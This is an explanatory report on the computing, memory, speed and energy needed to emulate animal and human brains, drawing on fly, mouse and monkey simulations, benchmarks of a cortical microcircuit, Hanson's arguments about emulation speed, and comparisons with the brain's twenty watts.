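If synapses are event-driven, meaning they are updated only when a spike arrives, compute no longer scales with the number of synapses. At a mean firing rate of 1 Hz, each synapse takes only 10 FLOP/s, and a single compartment takes as much compute as 120,000 synapses. Compartments then account for most of the compute in every animal in the table, and the requirement grows with the number of neurons. The mouse's share of the human total hardly changes, but the macaque's halves to 7 percent and the fly's rises by a factor of 3 to 30. Memory still scales with the number of synapses, except in the worm.

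The printed 2025 report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s for emulating a mouse brain, while its website, also by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s. As with the human figures, the difference comes from how often synapses are updated. Two to five operations per synapse at every time step would produce the higher figure.

### The fly on a single chip

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons built from the FlyWire connectome, a map of an adult female fly's brain. Every parameter came from earlier work except the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage. The simulation ran about 300 times slower than real time on one processor thread.

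An ordinary computer can run the model much faster than that. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator, Brian 2, and took 4.4 seconds to simulate each second of activity. They had merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, which left 15 million connections, but most of the difference probably came from software settings and from what each team included in its timing.

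Wang and colleagues then moved the network to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which process spikes as events. With input only to the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, simulating one second of activity took 54 milliseconds. That experiment puts little load on the chips because only about 0.3 percent of the neurons fire. When they made every neuron fire at random, raising the rate from 0.5 to 40 Hz made the simulation take 31 times longer on Loihi 2 but only 38 percent longer in Brian 2. Most of Brian 2's computation evidently doesn't depend on the number of spikes.

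A map published in *Cell* in September 2026 covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which FlyWire leaves out. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) ran all 166,700 of that map's neurons on one low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

| Run | Hardware | Connections | Input | Slowdown factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
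| Shiu and colleagues | one processor thread | 50 million synapses, unmerged | sugar | 300 |
| Wang and colleagues | Brian 2, conventional computer | 15 million | sugar / all neurons at 40 Hz | 4.4 / 14 |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 15 million | sugar / all neurons at 40 Hz | 0.054 / 5.8 |
| Ye | one FPGA | 25.6 million | images of handwritten digits | 0.87 |

Ye's main difficulty was memory, as in the human-sized runs. At 41 bits per neuron, the voltages and other changing values needed 6.83 megabits, but the chip had only 6.27. Keeping them in external memory would have required transferring 17 gigabytes per second, nearly seven times what that memory could deliver. Ye therefore packed each neuron's values into 24 bits. Only about 42 percent of spikes still matched the uncompressed version exactly, though the correlation between the two versions' overall network activity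 was above 0.99. The chip fell slightly behind real time when given a completely white image, which drove more activity.

Home computers can also run a fly brain model. The web page *A real fly brain* runs 139,255 brain neurons and 23,188 nerve-cord neurons in a browser, after a download of about 300 megabytes, and connects them to a simulated body with 67 parts. When the user presses a key, a neuron fires and the fly walks, but the programmer wrote the leg rhythm by hand. Eon Systems, the company Shiu has since joined, showed an embodied version of the fly model in March 2026. A simulated fly's walking is weak evidence about the brain model unless the wiring produces the leg movements.

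### How well the fly model predicts a fly

Shiu and colleagues tested their model against living flies, mostly by activating or silencing neurons and watching whether the fly extended its proboscis to feed. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent agreed with the experiments. Without a screen of 106 cell types, most of which had no effect in the model or the fly, the figure is 84 percent. The model's behavior depended on its wiring. Activating its sugar-sensing neurons always made the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fire, but when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

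This is good evidence about two circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae, but it is not a validated emulation of a fly. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the model got a cell type called Phantom wrong. Phantom is inhibitory, and in a real fly it probably works by quieting another inhibitory neuron. The model also leaves out neuropeptides (signalling molecules that act more slowly and widely than ordinary transmitters), gap junctions, the shapes of neurons and any change in synaptic strength. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate.

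Most of these gaps would take little computing to fill. Giving every neuron a background firing rate means storing 127,400 more numbers, but somebody has to measure them first. In flies, the transmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons. Nobody can yet predict which it does at a given connection, and a faster computer would not settle the question. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, false positives in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

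### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a far more detailed model, which Kuriyama and colleagues ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The model covers the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and includes the neurons' branches and the electrical signals across their membranes. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. He added that models this detailed commonly run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

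Feng and colleagues report that the simulation used 145,728 nodes and an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s. These figures are hard to reconcile at first with the 20 graphics processors that Schons needs for the same animal.

| | Schons's estimate | Fugaku run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 70 million, whole brain | 9 million, cortex only |
| Neuron model | single point | branched, biophysical |
| Rated speed of the hardware | 10^16 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
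| Speed used | all of it, by assumption | 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Slowdown factor | 1, by assumption | 32 |
| Operations per neuron per simulated second | 1.4 × 10^8 | 2.6 × 10^10 |

The first column assumes 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per graphics processor, as in Schons's human estimate. Fugaku had 40 times the rated speed, took 32 times as long and simulated an eighth as many neurons, so it used about 10,000 times as much rated capacity per neuron. A factor of about 180 comes from the extra arithmetic in each neuron. The remaining factor of 55 comes from idle hardware, since Fugaku reached only 1.8 percent of its rated speed, while the estimate of 20 processors assumes that they never wait for data. (The ratings also aren't quite comparable. Fugaku's is for 64-bit arithmetic, and the estimates for graphics processors assume 16-bit.)

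Twenty processors should have enough memory for the simplest mouse model, but they would probably run it well below real time. Fugaku's achieved arithmetic speed was no higher than the theoretical peak of those 20 processors.

Simpler models of mouse cortex ran at similar speeds in the late 2000s. Lu and colleagues list a run of IBM's C2 simulator that took 33.6 seconds per simulated second. It had 16 million simple neurons with 8,000 synapses each, about five times as many synapses in total as the Fugaku model. A network of 58 million neurons, the scale of a rat's cortex, took 65 seconds per simulated second. Modellers have used much of the newer hardware's capacity to simulate more detail inside each neuron.

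The Fugaku model is based on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions, so it isn't a copy of any one mouse's brain. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain, the MICrONS volume, is only 0.2 percent of the whole.

### Marmosets and macaques

Large monkey models are rarer, and the published ones fall well short of a complete macaque brain. The OACM simulator has run a marmoset brain model on up to 174 nodes. C2 had already used a machine with 144 terabytes of memory to simulate a cat cortex model with 1.6 billion neurons, more than twice as many as in a whole marmoset brain. Each simulated second took 643 seconds to run per hertz of average firing rate.

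NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* reports that a team at the University of Sussex ran a model of the macaque visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on one desktop graphics processor in 35 percent less time than an earlier supercomputer run. The team used procedural connectivity, which generates connections when they are needed instead of storing them, and which would not work for an emulation's wiring. Storing the connections at 17 bytes each would have taken about 400 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor holds, even though the network has less than a thousandth of a macaque's neurons.

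Nobody appears to have simulated a whole macaque brain at the level of single neurons, but the table allows a rough estimate of the hardware needed. Four current graphics processors have enough rated speed for a point-neuron model, but storing its synapses would take 240 to 2,400 of them, with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Existing supercomputers are large enough, since they have already run networks the size of a human brain.

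### Does the fly's lesson apply to larger brains?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, is the main barrier to better brain emulations. It estimates that an emulation project for an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If one low-cost chip is enough to run the model, almost none of that money would be spent on running it.

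The worm is stronger evidence for this view than the fly. The fly's full connectome has been available only since 2024, so the absence of a validated emulation might mean that nobody has had time to build one. Researchers have had a worm connectome since 1986, and simulating the worm in real time requires only about 10^9 FLOP/s in the table, even with five compartments per neuron. Schons says that a 1980s chip could run 2,000 simple neurons. By his own figure of one to ten million operations per second for each neuron, no chip of that decade could have done this in real time, because it would take at least 2 gigaFLOP/s. But a slower simulation would have been enough to test a worm model, and hardware has not been the limiting factor for decades.

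Recording the worm's neurons has been much harder than simulating them. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in an immobilised worm and less than a third in a moving one, because the animal bends and swings its head too much for software to follow the cells. Missing theory may also be part of the problem, since better recordings won't help a model whose equations leave out neuropeptides.

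Missing data is also the first obstacle to emulating a mouse or a human, since neither has a complete connectome. Hardware might still be inadequate once the data arrived. If an emulation needed as much detail as the Fugaku model, at 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron per second, a fly would need about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is the combined rated speed of 7 graphics processors, but it would take perhaps 400 if they achieved as small a fraction of their rated speed as Fugaku did. A human brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which would take more than a thousand El Capitan supercomputers running at full speed. A fly needs little compute at either level of detail, so its low requirement doesn't indicate which level a human emulation would need.

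Finding the right parameters takes far more computing than running the finished model once, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave this fitting out of their hardware estimates. Ten thousand one-second trials of the fly model would take about 28 hours in Brian 2, because each takes ten seconds to run. For the mouse cortex, the same number of trials would occupy nearly all of the Fugaku supercomputer for almost four days. For a human-sized network, they would occupy the 14,012 graphics processors of Fudan University's Digital Brain for more than a week. Larger brains have more parameters, so they would probably need many more trials.

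A shortage of data could further increase the computing needed to fit a model of a large brain. The largest recordings in mice follow a million neurons about 20 times a second, while Schons estimates that recording the whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* predicts that physical limits on recording will force modellers of mammalian brains to extrapolate from partial data. They would have to infer most parameters from anatomy, then run the model to check whether it produces plausible activity.

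## Running an emulation slower or faster than real time

Throughput is the total brain activity a machine computes per second, while speed is how fast any one brain runs. Doubling the hardware doubles throughput, since a second emulation can run beside the first, but it may not make the first one faster. Ten thousand trials of a model can run at the same time on separate machines, but a single emulated day can't be divided that way because each moment depends on the one before.

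Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run at a different speed from the original brain. Running it at half speed halves the FLOP/s and memory bandwidth it needs, but it still needs the same memory capacity.

A point-neuron model of a human brain with event-driven synapses takes about 10^16 FLOP/s to run in real time. At a thousandth of that speed it would need 10^13 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of what one graphics processor can do. But storing 10^14 learning synapses would take 2.4 petabytes at either speed, the combined memory of about 8,300 Blackwell Ultra processors. That many processors could run the model in real time at 1 percent of their rated speed if communication between them were fast enough, so slowing the model down would not reduce the number needed.

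A slow emulation could keep its synapses on drives instead of in memory. At any speed, the drives would have to hold all 2.4 petabytes of synapse records. At a mean firing rate of 1 Hz, the program would have to read about that much data for each second of brain time. With drives that together delivered 10 terabytes per second, the emulation would run about 240 times slower than real time, or 480 times slower if it also wrote changed synapse strengths back.

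### The communication limit

Adding processors shortens the computation, because each has fewer neurons to update. It doesn't shorten the exchange of spikes between them, which has to happen at least once per shortest signal delay in the model, before any new spike can take effect. This sets a ceiling:

maximum speed, in multiples of real time = shortest delay ÷ time per exchange

If the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, one second of brain time requires 10,000 exchanges between processors. At 10 microseconds each, they take 0.1 seconds, so the model can't run more than 10 times faster than real time. At 1 microsecond each, the limit is 100 times real time, however many processors the machine has.

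| Shortest delay | Ceiling at 10 µs per exchange | Ceiling at 1 µs per exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 ms | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 ms | 80 | 800 |
| 1.5 ms | 150 | 1,500 |
| 5 ms | 500 | 5,000 |

Feng and colleagues report a measured latency of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on the supercomputer LineShine. Their brain simulator, CerebroSim, works best with routes of up to three hops, which would lower the maximum speed for a 0.1-millisecond delay to about 30 times real time.

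An emulation has to use the signal delays of the brain it copies, although modellers can choose longer ones for other simulations. According to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), signals take a fraction of a millisecond between neurons a few micrometres apart and several milliseconds between brain regions. If each region had its own group of processors, the groups could exchange spikes less often. But the cortex is a continuous sheet, so wherever the program divides it, some close neighbours end up on different processors. Gap junctions have no delay, so cells joined by one must share a processor or exchange voltages at every time step.

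A program can also run ahead and correct its errors, as the OACM simulator does. Feng and colleagues found that synchronising every 20 steps worked best. With longer intervals, the program redid much more work and ran no faster.

### How far ordinary computers get

Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, measured this limit on four 16-core machines linked by Ethernet. They modelled the run time on n cores as

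T = α/n + β log₂ n + γ(n − 1)/n

The first term is the computation time, which falls as the work is divided among more cores. The second is the latency of the exchanges, which grows with the number of cores, n (in proportion to n − 1 for some communication methods). The third is the time spent transferring the spikes. Only the first term shrinks as n rises, so beyond some point extra cores make the program slower.

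Suppose one second of brain time takes 1,000 seconds to compute on one core (α), and each doubling of the number of cores adds 0.01 seconds of latency (β). Ignoring the third term, the model runs fastest on 0.69 × α/β cores, or about 69,000. The computation then takes 0.014 seconds and the exchanges between cores take 0.16 seconds, so the model runs less than six times faster than real time.

Zenke and Gerstner found that a network of 4,000 neurons ran faster than real time on one machine, but that spreading it over all four machines slowed their own simulator, Auryn. A network of 25,000 neurons ran at most about five times faster than real time. Lengthening the delay in the smaller network from 0.2 to 20 milliseconds let the program use extra cores more effectively. They concluded that ordinary clusters were limited to about ten times real-time speed, and that going well beyond this would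 require special hardware.

When synapses could learn, processes waited longer for each other because each spike took more work and some processes had more spikes than others. Parts of the computation also stopped getting faster as Zenke and Gerstner added cores, and they suspected that limited memory bandwidth was the cause.

### Twelve years of the cortical microcircuit

Since 2014, the standard speed test has been a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses. The shortest signal delay between its neurons is 0.1 milliseconds. *Constructive community race* collects the results up to 2023.

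| Year | Hardware | Slowdown factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, custom chips | 20 |
| 2018 | 12 conventional computers | 2.5 |
| 2018 | one graphics processor | 1.8 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, improved software | 1.0 |
| 2021 | one graphics processor | 0.70 |
| 2022 | two conventional computers | 0.53 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 0.25 |
| 2023 | one graphics processor | 0.27 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 |
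| 2026 | four Graphcore processors | 0.044 |

Conventional processors are still below Zenke and Gerstner's limit. The best graphics processor result is 3.7 times real-time speed, and *Constructive community race* explains why exceeding ten times would be hard. One widely used program starts four separate calculations on the graphics processor at every step, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start. Starting them therefore takes at least 10 microseconds per 0.1-millisecond step, which limits the program to ten times real-time speed. Researchers are aiming for 100 times, which leaves one microsecond for the whole step, and a modern network link takes half of that to deliver a message.

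Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current record of 22.7 times real time, or 4.4 microseconds per step, in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. They used chips designed for machine learning, in which each of 1,472 cores has its own small, fast memory, and divided the synapses so that each core needed spikes from only one group of neurons. Delivering the spikes was still the slowest stage. On average, a thread (one of six tasks that a core runs in turn) had only 2.7 active synapses per step, but the busiest had about 18, and all the others had to wait for it.

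When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time. Four chips were the fewest that could hold the model, and spreading it over eight added more communication time than it saved in computation. At the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain with 10^14 synapses would need about 1.3 million chips.

The microcircuit may be hard to simulate for its size. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) argues that larger networks are less densely connected and so easier to simulate relative to their size. So far, though, larger networks have run much more slowly. Golosio and colleagues ran their macaque visual cortex model, with 4.13 million neurons, about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors. OACM took 13 seconds to simulate 1.5 seconds of activity in a marmoset model with 9.7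 million neurons, about 9 times slower than real time.

### Hanson's argument about speed

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed. He thinks this probably holds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If he is right, a thousand hours of emulated time would cost about the same whether one brain runs for an hour at a thousand times human speed or a thousand brains each run for an hour at human speed.

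One premise is that brains are so parallel that dividing the neurons among twice as many processors doubles an emulation's speed. CerebroSim supports this over a limited range, since 16 times as many nodes made a simulation of a quarter of the brain about 14 times faster. The marmoset model scaled less well. In OACM, tripling the nodes made it only 1.4 times faster, so each simulated second took more than twice as much total node time. In NEST, tripling the nodes made it four times slower. The number of processors needed is roughly proportional to speed only while each processor has enough computation to mask the time spent communicating, and in the microcircuit this stopped being true at about 20 times real time.

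Hanson accepts that cost stops being proportional to speed when an emulation runs very slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives his reason, which is that halving the speed halves the computing cost but not the memory cost. Slowing down therefore stops being worthwhile once memory costs more than computing. His middle estimate for that point is a ten-billionth of human speed, within a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth.

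On current hardware, storage and arithmetic balance at a speed much higher than a ten-billionth of human speed. Memory capacity already limits a point-neuron model on graphics processors at real time. The roadmap's compartment model, which needs 10^21 FLOP/s and 48 petabytes, would reach the balance at about 12 times slower than real time, or several hundred times slower if the processors reached only the 1.8 percent of rated speed seen on Fugaku. Cheap drives would make slower speeds worthwhile, but a ten-billionth of human speed would require storage to be extremely cheap compared with arithmetic, or a model that does far more arithmetic per stored byte.

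### A million times faster

Estimates that an emulation could run a million times faster than real time come from comparing signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. But this ratio is the possible speed-up only if the machine is no larger than a brain. A signal that crosses 10 centimetres of brain at 120 metres per second takes 0.8 milliseconds. In a machine 50 metres across, the electronic signal takes 0.33 microseconds, so the emulation could run at most about 2,500 times faster than real time.

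The table shows how far a signal at half the speed of light can travel before it is due.

| Speed relative to real time | Distance for a 0.1 ms delay | Distance for a 5 ms delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 150 m | 7.5 km |
| 1,000 | 15 m | 750 m |
| 10,000 | 1.5 m | 75 m |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 cm | 75 cm |

These distances would allow a thousand-fold speed-up, even on a large machine, if it kept neighbouring neurons within a few metres of each other. But today's networks are too slow for this, because an exchange would have to take less than 0.1 microseconds.

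At a million times real time, a 0.1-millisecond step would last 0.1 nanoseconds. One clock cycle of the Graphcore chip takes 0.54 nanoseconds, and reading a core's own memory takes six cycles. That read would limit the chip to about 31,000 times real time, before it did any arithmetic or sent any spikes. A million-fold emulation would therefore need a different kind of hardware.

The closest existing example, BrainScaleS, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, whose voltage changes as the neuron's would but 10,000 times faster. So far it has run only a reduced version of the microcircuit, because one silicon wafer has 43 million synapses and the full model needs 300 million. At that density, 10^14 synapses would take more than two million wafers, far too many to fit within the distances in the table. Newer circuits could be denser than these, which use old 180-nanometre technology, but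 they would still have to reproduce one particular brain's wiring and learning.

Finer detail lowers the maximum speed further. At level 9 of the roadmap, which tracks the positions of protein complexes, a step lasts one microsecond. The particle simulations suggest that even a single spine could need more arithmetic than one graphics processor provides, so several processors would have to split each neuron and exchange data at every step. If each exchange took one microsecond, the model could run no faster than real time. Tracking single molecules with femtosecond steps would limit the speed to a billionth of real time.

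### Contact with the world, and testing

An emulation connected to a robot or talking to a person has to keep up at every moment. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes true real time, in which the computer finishes every step on schedule, from mean real time, in which only the total running time matches the simulated time. The number of spikes varies from step to step, so a machine that is fast enough on average can still fall behind during a burst of activity, just when a robot needs to react.

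At the Digital Brain's slowdown factors of 65 to 119, an emulation would take between five and ten minutes to speak a five-second sentence. It could exchange letters with people but not hold a conversation. A simulated body and environment could run at the same slow pace, so they would need proportionally less compute and the emulation would notice nothing unusual.

To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, one second of someone else's speech would seem to last 17 minutes. Hanson suggests that an emulation at this speed would need a body about a millimetre tall for its movements to feel natural. He also expects emulations to meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. If human reaction time is 0.2 seconds, two emulations running a thousand times faster could be at most about 15 kilometres apart to meet comfortably.

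Running slowly also makes an emulation harder to test. To check that a microcircuit simulation is accurate, *Constructive community race* recommends simulating 15 minutes of activity and averaging the results over ten random seeds. The ten runs total two and a half hours of brain time, which takes less than seven minutes at the record speed but more than ten days at a slowdown factor of 100. Ten machines running in parallel at that slowdown could finish in about a day.

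Tests of learning can't be divided up this way, because researchers have to run the emulation through the night to find out whether it remembers on Tuesday what it learned on Monday. At the Digital Brain's speeds, one simulated day would take two to four months. The emulation wouldn't need live contact with the world, since researchers could give it recorded sights and sounds and compare its responses with the original person's. But if a missing mechanism caused errors that built up over simulated weeks, researchers might wait years to see the errors.

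## Energy use compared with the brain's twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In the 1940s the physiologists Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt compared the blood entering and leaving the brain, and found that 100 grams of brain use about 3.3 millilitres of oxygen a minute. At that rate, a 1.4-kilogram brain uses 46 millilitres a minute. Burning glucose releases roughly 20 joules per millilitre of oxygen, which gives 15 watts. The more familiar 20 watts comes from a simpler calculation with round numbers, in which the brain uses a fifth of the resting body's 100 watts or so.

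Neurons use most of this energy to pump back ions (charged atoms) that cross their membranes during signalling. David Attwell and colleagues estimated the energy budget of rodent cortex from the number of ions each process moves. About 50 percent of the energy used for signalling goes on reversing currents at the receiving side of synapses, 21 percent on spikes, 20 percent on maintaining the resting voltage and 9 percent on releasing and recycling neurotransmitter. General upkeep, such as making proteins and membranes, is separate and takes perhaps a quarter of the brain's total.

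Dividing the brain's power by its number of synaptic events gives a figure that can be compared with a computer's:

energy per synaptic event = power ÷ (number of synapses × mean firing rate)

With 10^14 synapses and a mean rate of 1 Hz, the brain's 20 watts comes to 0.2 picojoules (2 × 10^-13 joules) per synaptic event. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, the figure could be anywhere from 0.004 picojoules (10^15 synapses at 5 Hz) to 2 picojoules (10^14 synapses at 0.1 Hz). These figures include the energy the brain uses for spikes and upkeep, so the right comparison is with a computer's total power draw at the wall, which also covers much more than simulating synapses.

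### Measurements on one network

*Constructive community race* defines a computer's energy per synaptic event as the wall-socket energy used while the simulation advances, divided by the number of synaptic events in that time. This excludes the energy used to build the network. The cortical microcircuit used for speed tests produces about 9.6 billion synaptic events in ten seconds of brain time. The table combines the paper's results up to 2023 with later ones collected by Schöfmann and colleagues.

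| Year | Hardware | Nanojoules per synaptic event | Slowdown factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 12 conventional computers | 9,900 | 2.5 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 4,400 | 20 |
| 2018 | one graphics processor (Tesla V100) | 470 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, improved software | 600 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | one graphics processor (RTX 2080 Ti) | 250 | 1.1 |
| 2022 | one conventional computer | 330 | 0.67 |
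| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 280 | 0.25 |
| 2023 | one graphics processor (RTX 4090) | 74 | 0.27 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 48 | 0.05 |
| 2024 | one FPGA | 21, or 9 for its logic fabric alone | 0.79 |
| 2026 | four Graphcore processors | 13 | 0.044 |

The 2026 figure is about 65,000 times the brain's 0.2 picojoules. It also understates the system's energy use, because Schöfmann and colleagues measured only the power of the four processors, while the neuroAIx figure includes external memory and other parts on the circuit boards. The processors together drew about 290 watts. If the host computer and other equipment drew another 750 watts, Graphcore's lead over neuroAIx would disappear.

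### Idle power and the ranking

A chip draws power even when no spikes arrive. *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems*, a 2019 paper, models the energy of each time step as a baseline power multiplied by the length of the step, plus fixed amounts for processing neurons and synapses, plus a small amount for each neuron updated and each synaptic event. Only the energy for synaptic events depends directly on the number of events. When the network is quiet, the rest is divided among fewer events, so each event appears to take more energy.

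SpiNNaker's energy per event fell sevenfold between 2018 and 2019 on the same kind of chip, mainly because better software finished the work 20 times sooner. The 2019 team measured the whole machine's energy use by pointing a software-controlled camera at an energy meter and taking readings 12 hours apart. According to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, the simpler version of the network needed 6.6 circuit boards, but the system allocated 12. If the spare boards drew as much power as the busy ones, switching them off would have cut the energy per event from 600 nanojoules to about 330. SpiNNaker would then have ranked ahead of the 2018 graphics processor.

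Some older comparisons leave out baseline power. *Power, Energy and Speed of Embedded and Server Multi-Cores* (2015) reports 2,200 nanojoules per event on an embedded processor board and 9,800 on a server. It also quotes 5,700 for IBM's Compass simulator on an Intel processor, but that figure excludes a large baseline, so Compass may well have used more energy than the server. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) lists values from 1,100 to 5,700 nanojoules, also without the baseline.

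Using more machines to gain speed can also waste energy. In 2022, running the microcircuit on two conventional computers instead of one made it about 25 percent faster but raised the energy per event from 330 to 480 nanojoules.

### From one microcircuit to a human brain

At 10^14 synaptic events per second, each nanojoule per event adds 100 kilowatts. Simulating a human brain in real time would therefore take 1.3 megawatts at the efficiency of the 2026 Graphcore result, 7.4 megawatts at that of the 2023 graphics processor, and about a gigawatt at that of the 12 computers of 2018. With 10^15 synapses, all three figures would be ten times as high.

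These totals are probably too low, because the microcircuit is unusually active. Its neurons fire 3.2 times a second and have 3,880 synapses each, so each neuron's share of the machine's fixed power is spread over about 12,400 synaptic events per second. An average human neuron would have only about 1,200, assuming the brain has 10^14 synapses and its neurons fire at 1 Hz.

Memory requirements increase the energy use further. The 1.3 million Graphcore chips needed to store 10^14 synapses would draw about 95 megawatts at the rate Schöfmann and colleagues measured. Running in real time, the machine would use 95 megajoules per second of brain time if its chips drew as much power while waiting as while working. To reduce this to 1.3 megajoules, it would have to run the brain about 70 times faster than real time.

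Slow machines have the opposite problem, since they draw power for longer:

energy per simulated second = power × slowdown factor

A machine that runs 100 times slower than real time has to run for 100 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, and it draws power the whole time. Fudan University's Digital Brain ran on 14,012 graphics processors. If each drew 300 watts, together they drew 4.2 megawatts. At its fastest, the simulation ran 65 times slower than real time, so each simulated second would have taken about 270 megajoules. A 20-watt brain uses that much energy in about five months.

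TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), part of a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, gives LineShine's power as 42.2 megawatts. CerebroSim used 81 percent of the machine's nodes, which would draw about 34 megawatts. At that power, the 2,900 seconds of computation that Feng and colleagues report would take about 10^11 joules, as much as a 20-watt brain uses in nearly 160 years. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because TOP500 measures power while a machine is doing dense arithmetic, and processors waiting for memory usually draw less. The energy per simulated second is unknown without a slowdown factor for the run.

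### Where the energy goes

Arithmetic accounts for very little of this energy. Simulating the microcircuit takes about 18 floating-point operations per synaptic event, including each event's share of the neuron updates. The most efficient supercomputer on the 2026 lists, a small French machine called KAIROS, performs 73.28 billion operations per joule on the standard benchmark, or 13.6 picojoules per operation. At that rate, 18 operations would take 0.25 nanojoules, which is 2 percent of the Graphcore figure and 0.3 percent of the figure for the 2023 graphics processor.

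Moving the 256 bytes needed to deliver a spike to a learning synapse takes 8 nanojoules at 4 picojoules per bit, a typical figure for memory stacked beside the processor. That is more than 30 times the energy used by the arithmetic. Graphcore's chips avoid external memory, but they still draw power while their threads wait for the busiest one.

The supercomputer rankings show the same gap. LineShine reaches 2,198 petaFLOP/s on the standard benchmark, which reuses data heavily, but only 22 petaFLOP/s on a second benchmark with scattered memory access. CerebroSim sustained 24 petaFLOP/s on most of LineShine. At 34 megawatts, that is 0.7 billion operations per joule, about a hundredth of KAIROS's figure.

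More detailed simulations use more energy mainly because they require more operations. The mouse cortex simulation used about 92 percent of Fugaku, which draws 29.9 megawatts, and took up to 32 seconds per simulated second. That is nearly 100 joules per neuron per simulated second, roughly 100,000 times what the 2023 graphics processor used for a point neuron. The mouse simulation also performed about 100,000 times as many operations per neuron, so each operation took about the same energy in both. At 100 joules per neuron, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would need more than 8 terawatts, over twice the world's average electricity use of about 3.5 terawatts.

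### Power for each level of detail

The table converts the roadmap's compute estimates into the power needed to emulate a brain in real time. One column uses KAIROS's efficiency and the next uses CerebroSim's. The last column gives a physical minimum, explained below.

| FLOP/s | Level in the roadmap | At KAIROS's efficiency | At CerebroSim's efficiency | Landauer minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
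| 10^18 | 4, spiking neurons | 14 megawatts | 1.4 gigawatts | 0.18 watts |
| 10^22 | 5, electrophysiology | 140 gigawatts | 14 terawatts | 1.8 kilowatts |
| 10^25 | 6, metabolome | 140 terawatts | 14,000 terawatts | 1.8 megawatts |
| 10^30 | 9, positions of complexes | 1.4 × 10^7 terawatts | 1.4 × 10^9 terawatts | 180 gigawatts |
| 10^43 | 10, single molecules | 1.4 × 10^20 terawatts | 1.4 × 10^22 terawatts | 1.8 × 10^12 terawatts |

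A large data centre could supply 14 megawatts. A level 5 emulation would need 4 percent of the world's electricity even at KAIROS's efficiency, though reading the roadmap's formula as operations per millisecond reduces this to 14 gigawatts. Level 6 would need about 40 times the world's electricity supply.

Shorter number formats could lower these totals. KAIROS's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, and simulated neurons may need only 32 or 16 bits. El Capitan runs 9.6 times faster on a benchmark that allows mixed precision than on the standard benchmark. A similar gain would cut the power needed for 10^22 FLOP/s to about 15 gigawatts. But the mixed-precision benchmark consists of large matrix multiplications, which suit the fast low-precision circuits in modern chips much better than neuron equations do.

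### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An operation that turns two 64-bit numbers into one erases about 64 bits, so it must release at least 1.8 × 10^-19 joules. KAIROS uses about 70 million times as much per operation.

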